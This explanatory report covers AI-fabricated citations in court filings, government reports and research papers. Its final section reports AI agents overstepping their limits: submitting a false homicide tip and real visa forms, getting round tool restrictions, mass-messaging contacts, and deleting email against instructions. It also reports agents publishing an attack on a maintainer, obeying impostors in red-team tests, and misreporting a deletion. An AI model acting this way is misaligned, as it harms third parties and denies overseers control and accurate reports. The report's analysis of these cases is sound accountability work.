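The number of new cases per quarter has fallen in 2026, according to Robert, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The total keeps rising because the list is cumulative, so a rising total does not mean that the problem is still growing.

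Part of this fall probably reflects rulings that have yet to be added to the database. Those four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, although the database held only about 712 when 2025 ended. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older rulings, and the recent quarters will grow too. In May he told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the flow had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, and both of the quarters he might have meant now stand above 400. Some real decline still seems likely, because at its present pace the fourth quarter would end near 200, and late additions would have to double that to match the spring.

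The database can't show how common false citations are. It counts only decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. NPR quotes Charlotin as suspecting "many, many, many more". There is also no total number of AI-assisted filings to compare the count with. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered, and he may be right, but without that total the count could also fit a much larger problem.

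Whether AI was involved is often a guess. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so roughly four in five do not record which AI product was used, if any. People invented and garbled citations before 2022 too, but a judge who now sees a case that does not exist will tend to assume AI was involved. The entries also contain clerical errors. Stanford CIS (2025) examined 117 American entries tagged as involving lawyers or their staff and found that two concerned self-represented litigants and one was a duplicate.

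The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the errors are now often false quotations and misstatements of real law. These take longer to find than a nonexistent case, so a decline in rulings could partly reflect errors that are harder to catch.

### Who bears the cost

The person who signs a filing is answerable for its citations, but other people often lose more. The clearest example is *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal case from early 2026. A lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings, and the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits. Rule 11 protects a represented client from fines for a lawyer's legal arguments, but losing the case can cost the client far more than any fine.

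In the divorce case *Jennifer M. Prososki v. Jason C. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court responded to fabricated citations by striking the husband's brief, dismissing his appeal and referring his lawyer for discipline. Oregon's Supreme Court has dismissed a petition for the same reason, as Buckley reported in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). In *Ader*, a New York case, the court ordered both the clients and their lawyer to compensate the other side, according to the American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

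Letting clients suffer for their lawyers' fabricated citations is hardest to justify in criminal cases. The defendant in *State v. Smith* lost some of the arguments in his appeal because of citations he had no practical way to check. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal. A convicted person might in principle sue the lawyer for negligence, but that doesn't replace a properly argued appeal.

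Many clients are not harmed, though. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their fee dispute, and Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

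When a filing cites fabricated cases, the opponent has to search for each one and explain to the judge that it can't be found. Some opponents recover their costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Californian lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Most opponents probably get nothing back, since only 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill counted record any sum above a dollar, and those sums include fines, which do not go to the opponent.

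Fabricated citations also harm the courts. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted by AFP, pointed to the harm to judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. False law can also get into a judgment. For *H. C. v. Contreras*, a May 2026 appeal in California, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as sources of the false material and classes the AI use as implied. The appeal court reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

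### Do sanctions deter?

These fines may do little to deter a lawyer who thinks only about money. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours, worth $600 of the lawyer's time. The median sum in the American lawyer entries is $3,000, so the expected fine exceeds the saving from skipping the check only if the chance of being caught and fined is above one in five. The chance is probably well below that. But most lawyers have more to lose than the fine. Vaquill counted 116 entries with a professional sanction, and a six-month suspension or a headline can badly damage a practice.

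Some lawyers repeat the error after a judge has caught them. Scientific American describes one who promised it would not happen again and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". At least one other lawyer was sanctioned in the same week for continuing after a warning. These cases are extreme, and they are weak evidence about the lawyers who began checking their citations after reading about *Mata*, because those lawyers never appear in a database of failures.

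The fall in new cases during 2026 is consistent with deterrence, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. That explanation is plausible for products that search before they answer, but less convincing for models working from memory, since Liu and colleagues found more false citations from GPT-5.1 than from the best version of GPT-4o. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare similar lawyers in stricter and more lenient courts, and the database was not built for that.

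Rollo's case suggests a further limit to penalties. He knew the risk, led his firm's training on it and still filed without checking. Brinsa notes that the court saw no point in sending him to another course. Penalties deter people who weigh a decision, but someone who skips a check under time pressure may not feel they are making one. In such cases, it may matter more that someone else in the office does the filing and cannot file until the check is done.

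### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to self-represented litigants, but what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. Judges usually start with a warning. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026, 30 involved people without lawyers. In 22 of these, the person received a warning, an admonishment or no recorded consequence. Three people had to pay, at most $1,000. In the other five, the court struck all or part of a filing, discounted a citation or restricted what the person could file later.

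The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock* is typical. The judge did not fine a petitioner who had cited fake authorities, but warned him that doing so again could end his suit and required a certification about AI use with every later filing. Courts are not always this lenient. Law360's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Leads To Sanctions In Wage Suit* reports that a Missouri court sanctioned a self-represented employer whose appeal brief contained only two genuine case citations out of 24.

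False citations are only part of what AI has changed for these litigants. Shah and Levy, researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California, studied how many people sue without a lawyer in federal court, using 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026 and 46 million entries from the courts' electronic records. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that self-represented plaintiffs brought about 11% of civil cases for two decades. In fiscal year 2025 their share reached 16.8%. They brought 41,490 cases that year, nearly double the earlier average.

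To see whether AI was behind this, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The share it flagged was 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. If the later 800 complaints were spread evenly over those four periods, the 2026 figure represents 36 of 200 complaints, and the true share could be from about 13% to 24%. The rise over the four periods is too steep to be chance.

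The pattern of growth also suggests that AI was a cause. The growth was concentrated in areas where complaints follow a formula, such as consumer credit and foreclosure, and was absent from patent and securities law. It appeared in 44 of the 50 states at once, which makes a local explanation unlikely. This evidence is circumstantial, and other things can raise filings. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, and nearly all of the additional cases were petitions to speed up immigration decisions. Online guides recommended drafting the petitions with Microsoft Copilot and filing them in Vermont because its court was fast, so AI, a backlog and online advice all contributed.

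AI-written text isn't necessarily false, and the study did not count false citations. If its 2025 detection rate held for all 41,490 self-represented cases that year, about 4,400 of them began with an AI-assisted complaint. By comparison, Charlotin's database lists 885 American rulings on self-represented litigants, from state and federal courts over more than three years. Either most of the AI-assisted complaints contained no false citations, which is plausible because complaints often cite little law, or most false citations led to no ruling.

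The volume of filings may be the greater burden for the courts. By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries from self-represented plaintiffs in the first 180 days of a case were 158% above the earlier average per court. More people can now bring a case, which matters to those who cannot afford a lawyer, but outcomes had barely changed, and there is little sign so far that these plaintiffs win more often.

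The sanctions that work on lawyers are less effective against self-represented litigants, who have no licence to lose and often little money. The Decoder describes a Minnesota man, living in his car, who used ChatGPT and Claude to help him refile a dismissed lawsuit and added 50 more filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again and ordered that any future filings from him be shredded. The insurer Nippon Life, which has faced such filings, has sued OpenAI instead.

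## Who answers for fabricated references in research papers and official reports?

In court, an opponent has a reason to look up each citation, and a judge can punish whoever signed the filing. Official reports and research papers usually have neither. An outsider has to notice the false reference, and then a client, minister or editor decides how to respond and sometimes takes no action.

### The Deloitte report

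In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000 (about US$290,000). The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which people on unemployment benefits can lose payments for missing appointments or other obligations. Newsday (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found errors in the report and alerted the media. The emails that DEWR later released include a journalist's enquiry that lists a book on the rule of law and the welfare agency Centrelink, with a publisher and page numbers. The book does not exist, although its supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, is a real scholar. On 27 August DEWR forwarded Deloitte more of the journalist's questions, which were about court cases.

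A corrected version appeared on the department's website five weeks later, on the Friday before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, reported that the original's errors included three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The new version omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list. Deloitte admitted using AI.

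The firm agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee and kept the rest. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, sent the department a letter of apology on 14 October. In it, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but mentioned neither AI nor the invented sources. According to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*, both the firm and the department maintained that the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations.

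Deloitte answered to the department, but the department had accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, so it had its own reason to prefer a quiet correction.

In November 2025 Deloitte faced a similar allegation in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a provincial report on the shortage of nurses and doctors that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Deloitte may have written the provincial report before the Australian refund, so it is weak evidence of whether the refund changed the firm's habits.

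### When the government is the author

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy, which the Cabinet had approved for public comment. News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". ITWeb (2026) puts the number of invented references at up to six, and DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) puts the share at 10% or more of the academic sources. African Insider reported that the department initially said the errors did not affect the policy's substance. But the minister, Solly Malatsi, called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and withdrew the whole draft 16 days after it was published (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

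The department suspended two officials while it investigated. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026), titled after Malatsi's own explanation, reports that the new draft has been delayed to March 2027. In November the officials rewriting it told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The consequences were heavier than in Australia, but they fell partly on South Africa as a whole, which still has no AI policy.

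In the United States, false references supported conditions on federal grants. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required organisations in its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices backed the idea with seven footnotes. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and groups that sued, checked the footnotes and found that two of the articles did not exist. Three more footnotes named real authors, but the journals they listed had never published the articles. Those authors had written similar articles, which did not support HHS either. One, cited for a claim about adolescents' sexual decisions, was about infections among adults with multiple partners.

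The footnotes mattered because Congress reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous research has shown to work. HHS conceded a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the policy in August while the case continues. The order contains no penalty for the footnotes, and Common Dreams reports that the judge did not reinstate about $67 million in grants that HHS had terminated. The judge could intervene only because the plaintiffs had a legal claim against the policy, and nobody could have brought such a claim over a false footnote in a purely advisory report.

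### How many research papers contain invented references

Researchers have counted false references much more thoroughly in scientific papers than in official reports. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review. A program looked up each title in two large databases. An AI model then removed items that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, and a Google Scholar search covered the rest.

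Even before ChatGPT, some titles failed such a search because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Projecting to the end of the year gives 146,932 invented references in 2025. Because the method estimates a total without judging individual references, false alarms mostly cancel out, but no editor could use it to accuse an author.

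Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University identified individual fabricated references in an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the audit's total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

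Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found in over three years. The audit relied on identifiers such as DOIs, the codes that publishers assign to articles, so it probably missed most invented references that had no working identifier. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include some errors that are not inventions. Both studies found the steepest rise from mid-2024, and that finding is more secure than either total.

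Computer science conferences show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the detection company GPTZero found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

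Anyone acting on such findings has to deal with false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers, and a cautious manual check confirmed 30 of them, in 14 papers. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, *Nature*, 2026) describes a check of the 100 most suspicious publications out of some 4,000. At least 65 cited something that did not seem to exist, 22 were false alarms and 13 remained unclear.

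Even a good detection tool produces many false alarms when fabricated references are rare. Suppose 300 of 100,000 references are fabricated, and a tool catches all 300 but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. It then raises 997 false alarms, and fewer than a quarter of its flags are right.

### What happens to the authors

Some conferences now reject papers that contain fabricated references. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, used software to screen its 2026 submissions. The software wrongly flagged some references, such as one to a real paper whose foreign title the authors had translated into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged submission. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal. ACL, a language technology conference, went further in 2026 and removed more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after experts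 confirmed that the references did not exist. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would suspend authors for a year. FlowingData (2026) quotes the announcement, under which each author is responsible for a paper's whole contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a nonexistent reference or a leftover comment from the model. CERN Courier (2026) adds that some authors must get later work through peer review before arXiv will take it, typically three times. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find the person who posted it. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) but doubted that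 anyone could police it at scale. They have a point, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban.

Journals' responses vary much more. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject them or ask for a revision. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and does not allow them to be resubmitted. But publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the published papers that Topaz's group identified, although they may not have known about most of them.

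### How this compares with the courts

| | Court filings | Official reports | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | The signer, under court rules and professional duties | The contractor or department, under a contract or internal rules | Every author, under the policy of the journal, conference or server |
| Who can detect | The opponent and the judge | Outside experts, journalists and occasionally a litigant | Reviewers, screening software, readers and the people cited |
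| Who can punish | The judge and the professional regulator | The client or minister, or a court if someone can sue | Editors, conferences, preprint servers and employers |
| What happens to the reference | The court can strike it | It goes if publicity forces a correction or withdrawal | It often stays, and others may cite it |

In principle, science has the widest duty to check references, because it extends to every author. Fabricated references should also be easiest to detect there, since most papers are in databases that anyone can search by title. But science lacks a person with a strong reason to look, such as the opposing side in a lawsuit. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that Jeff Hancock, an expert on AI misinformation, cited two nonexistent academic articles in a declaration for an American court. The opposing side found that one of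 them did not exist and asked the judge to exclude his evidence. A peer reviewer, who is usually an unpaid volunteer, might well have overlooked the same references.

People can partly fill that gap by spotting false claims about themselves. The accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he didn't recognise. This safeguard fails when the supposed author is also invented.

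Science does worst at removing fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived editing and peer review. Google Scholar also has a growing number of entries for nonexistent works, created only because papers cite them. Anyone who looks up an invented title may take its entry as confirmation that the work exists. No single body can remove these references from the scientific record, whereas Westlaw and Lexis could delete the invented judgment they had loaded.

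### Can an invented reference be a clerical slip?

After the GPTZero findings, the NeurIPS organisers replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper. For example, an author might describe a real paper to a language model, ask for a formatted entry and get back a garbled one. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post that quotes the reply, proposes calling a reference hallucinated if an average reader cannot work out in reasonable time which paper it refers to, even if the author had a real one in mind.

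If an entry is only garbled, the author should be able to name the real source, and that source should support the sentence that cites it. One confirmed case in *Testing Our Foundations* had a real title and the right venue but entirely wrong authors, which fits a formatting error well. Cabanac's case fits less well. The dental journal corrected the entry to cite a preprint Cabanac had really written, and Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, said that the paper's conclusions did not depend on the reference. Duane also said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the authors had independently verified all such suggestions, though the check evidently failed for this one.

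The HHS footnotes fail the test because the real articles did not support the claims. Deloitte's invented quotation also fails, because a formatting error can't add a sentence to a judgment. Deloitte's assurance that its findings still stood is also weaker than it sounds. When the lawyers in *Couvrette* deleted fake cases but kept the statements that depended on them, the court called it a coverup. Deloitte also removed sources and kept its conclusions, and its client accepted that. The comparison is a little unfair to Deloitte if the rewritten list contained real sources for the same points, but a reader would have to compare the two versions to know.

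How much a false reference matters also depends on how the paper uses it. An experiment can be sound even if one reference in its introduction is fake, but a review article has no experiment to support its conclusions. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, whose work Naddaf and Quill describe, argue that references serve as data in reviews and that inventing them can amount to fabricating data. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, and 18 of the 30 references in one paper appeared to be fabricated.

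Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and he favours a correction where these are incidental to the findings. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, would retract every such paper, partly to make other authors check their references. Topaz's rule seems fairer to the research, but it requires someone to determine whether the findings depend on each fabricated reference.

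There is some evidence that formatting errors do not explain all fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with hallucinated references, even the real references were more skewed towards prominent authors than those in similar papers, as one would expect if a model had chosen many of the sources rather than just formatted them. An editor who finds one invented reference therefore has good reason to check whether the real ones support the text.

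## When have AI agents submitted things nobody authorised?

On 18 July 2026 an AI agent run by Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder. Nobody had decided to send it, whereas a lawyer who files an invented case or a researcher who publishes an invented reference has at least decided to send the document. Anthropic did not notice for ten weeks.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

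The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released the previous October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. The agent filled in and submitted the tip form.

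CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) quotes the model's tip: "I may have information regarding this case." The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a particular street at the relevant time. The tip included a request for the police to get in touch if this was useful. The street's name came from the web page. The model had made up a plausible tip, much as models make up plausible citations.

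The agent's instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A false tip is arguably destructive, since it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But whoever wrote the instruction was probably thinking of things like deleted data, and a model could easily read it that way too.

The police never investigated the tip, because their system flagged it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the centre that vets such information. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the police first heard of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them. They then found it in their records.

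The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police. Those nine days are harder to excuse, because Anthropic knew by then that a murder file might contain a false witness and could not have been sure that the police had ignored the tip.

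Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this case and the others it covers as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate for the tip, but only because the police's spam filter caught it. Police can't depend on such a filter for long, since one strict enough to catch every fluent false tip would probably discard some real ones.

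### Visa applications on a live website

The same document sorts the unintended actions into four groups. In one, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and these are the only filings in the ordinary sense. In the other three, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

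Besides the police tip, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official about what are probably the same forms. According to the official, one of Anthropic's models sent the department one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 more in August, through the form on its public website. The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked its systems.

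*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agents sent incomplete applications after practice environments failed to load. This is a brief report on a small news site, so the detail needs some caution. If it is right, the agents were supposed to use a copy of the form and went to the real one when the copy didn't work.

Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, according to the White House task force it reported them to, so the application from May had gone unnoticed for about four months. If someone had spotted it at the time, Anthropic could have stopped the agents before they sent the other 19.

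Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This fits the paid data, the link shorteners and, if Cross's account is correct, the visa applications. It doesn't fit the police tip well, because the agent had set itself that task, the form worked, and no instruction prohibited using it. A model that had learned to stop at every obstacle might still have sent the tip, because to avoid sending it, the model needed to recognise that police officers might read the form and act on it.

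In an earlier risk report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. Anthropic thought that prompting could correct this. The Philadelphia case is a reason to doubt that prompts are enough, since the agent there had a list of prohibitions and did something that wasn't on it. In 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

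After finding the tip, Anthropic stopped the process that had produced it and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Of these measures, only suspending internet access makes a repeat impossible in those evaluations, and it does not prevent the same behaviour in customers' agents, which need the internet to be useful.

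### How much of this can outsiders check?

Almost everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic, the company that caused them. The Philadelphia police could confirm that the tip was in their records, and the State Department could confirm what happened to the applications, but neither could independently establish what instructions the agents had, how many other forms they submitted or when Anthropic first noticed. Anthropic describes only the cases it has "identified to date".

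Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but journalists can't ask unnamed organisations for their side. The police in Philadelphia did speak publicly, and their account was much angrier than Anthropic's.

Disclosure has also been largely voluntary. The American government relied on companies to regulate themselves until the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created on 4 October 2026, responded to Anthropic's report. The task force declared that notifying the government and repairing the harm is "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement specified no penalty for companies that do not comply.

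The critics are therefore mostly right. Nobody in Philadelphia knew about the tip until Anthropic called, so a company that said nothing might well have escaped notice. But Anthropic did report something embarrassing that nobody else had found. A rule that punished companies only for incidents they disclosed would give them a reason not to look for any.

### Agents in ordinary use

Private users have had comparable trouble with agents that run on OpenClaw. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that an OpenClaw assistant sent more than 500 messages after Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave it access to iMessage. It bombarded Boyd and his wife and also wrote to random contacts. Boyd had authorised the access but not the messages. The harm was mostly annoyance, but the assistant could have used the same access to write to an employer or a landlord.

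An explicit instruction to ask first doesn't always help. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm with her before acting on her inbox. It started deleting her emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She said the inbox was so large that the software had summarised the earlier conversation to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. Deleting email isn't a submission, but an instruction not to send anything could be lost in the same way.

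There is little evidence that agents have sent letters with legal consequences. In early 2026 an OpenClaw user posted that his assistant had misinterpreted his reply and started a dispute with the insurer Lemonade, and that Lemonade then reconsidered a claim it had been about to reject. This is his own account, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, he benefited from an email he had not meant to send, and an owner in that position has little reason to disown the email or report it.

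In a better documented case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent in February 2026. The agent looked him up online and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's anonymous operator later told him that they had neither asked for the post nor read it before it appeared, though this is hard to verify. The operator had also instructed the agent, in a description of its personality, to have strong opinions and not to back down, so the post was somewhat consistent with its instructions.

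Within days of the article about Shambaugh that no person had approved, the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that people had approved without checking. The site had to retract it because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

Goals that sound harmless can also lead to unwanted messages. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents with email accounts spent part of December 2025 trying to perform random acts of kindness. One of them sent an unsolicited thank-you letter to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the episode, noted that the agents had previously sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or inventions. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. People had knowingly given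 the agents a goal and a way to contact strangers, and had let the agents choose the recipients.

### Comments in other people's names

Government agencies often have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and anyone can submit a comment under any name. In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing its plan to phase out gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three replied that they hadn't written the comments submitted in their names and didn't know about them.

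Three cases are weak evidence of how many of the 20,000 comments used false names, because staff contacted few of the senders and fewer replied. There is also no evidence that an agent chose to use those names by itself. A consultant ran the campaign, and the false names could have come from a bad contact list or someone's dishonesty.

People were making unauthorised submissions on a far larger scale before language models could write a convincing letter. In a 2021 report, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of America's net neutrality rules in 2017 were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. The firms that were supposed to collect people's consent had mostly fabricated it. One college student submitted another 7.7 million, using software and invented names.

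Many of the fake comments in 2017 repeated the same text, which helped expose them, but a language model can word each comment differently. An agency would then have to ask the people named whether they sent the comments, as the Los Angeles regulator did, and most of them won't answer.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

In all the private cases above, only one person gave the agent orders. For *Agents of Chaos*, researchers set up OpenClaw agents with memory that lasted between conversations, their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner, but over two weeks twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, some normally and others trying to make something go wrong. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

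In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had lost a working email system.

Another agent refused when someone asked directly for a social security number in its owner's email. When the same person asked it to forward the full messages, it sent them, including the number and bank details. The agent evidently treated the number as confidential when the request mentioned it, but it did not check what was in the messages it forwarded.

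Agents sometimes obeyed researchers who impersonated their owners. One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in a channel where it already knew the owner's account, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and followed orders to delete its own files and hand over control. A researcher posing as an owner also got an agent to email its contacts an urgent, false accusation against a person the researchers had invented.

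These cases come from people who were trying to cause failures, so they aren't evidence of how often agents fail in normal use. The agents also resisted several of the attacks. But a malicious outsider could get a real business's agent to email a similar accusation that no staff member had written or approved. A recipient would reasonably assume that it came from staff, because it would be sent from the business's own account.

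### What was missing in each case

"Unauthorised" covers several different defects, and most of these cases had more than one.

| Case | Instructions | Consent of the person whose name or account it was | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | Silent on forms | No real witness existed | False |
| Visa applications | Exceeded, since the agent should have stopped | Not public | Incomplete, according to Cross |
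| Boyd's messages | Access granted, messages not requested | No | Not reported |
| Article about Shambaugh | Silent, according to the operator | Published under the agent's own name | Speculation about his motives |
| Air quality comments | A consultant ran the campaign | No, for at least three people | False about who sent them |
| Accusation in *Agents of Chaos* | Given by an impostor | No | False |

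Where the instructions didn't cover an action, it is safer to list the sites where an agent may submit something and block the rest than to add the missing prohibition. A ban on submitting forms would have worked in Philadelphia, but it would have covered only forms, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do on a random web page. Anthropic could have set up a list of allowed sites fairly easily for a test, but a personal assistant that may write only to approved contacts loses some of its value.

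More careful wording may not help when an agent exceeds its instructions. The visa agents should have stopped before submission, and Yue's assistant had been clearly told to ask first. Both needed software that held back the action whatever the model produced, such as a browser that would not press "submit" on a government site.

Neither measure protects the people whose names appeared on the air quality comments, because the organisers of such a campaign may want the comments to go out and their software may work as they intend. Only the people named can refuse, and they don't know about the comments unless the agency asks them.

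The Philadelphia tip would still have been wrong if an Anthropic employee had read and approved it. Anthropic could permit its agent to use a web form, but it had no right to permit a false witness statement to the police. The tip resembles a legal brief with invented cases in that respect. If a person had approved the tip, the failure would have been that they signed off without checking it, rather than that the agent acted without approval.

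### Has an agent filed something in court by itself?

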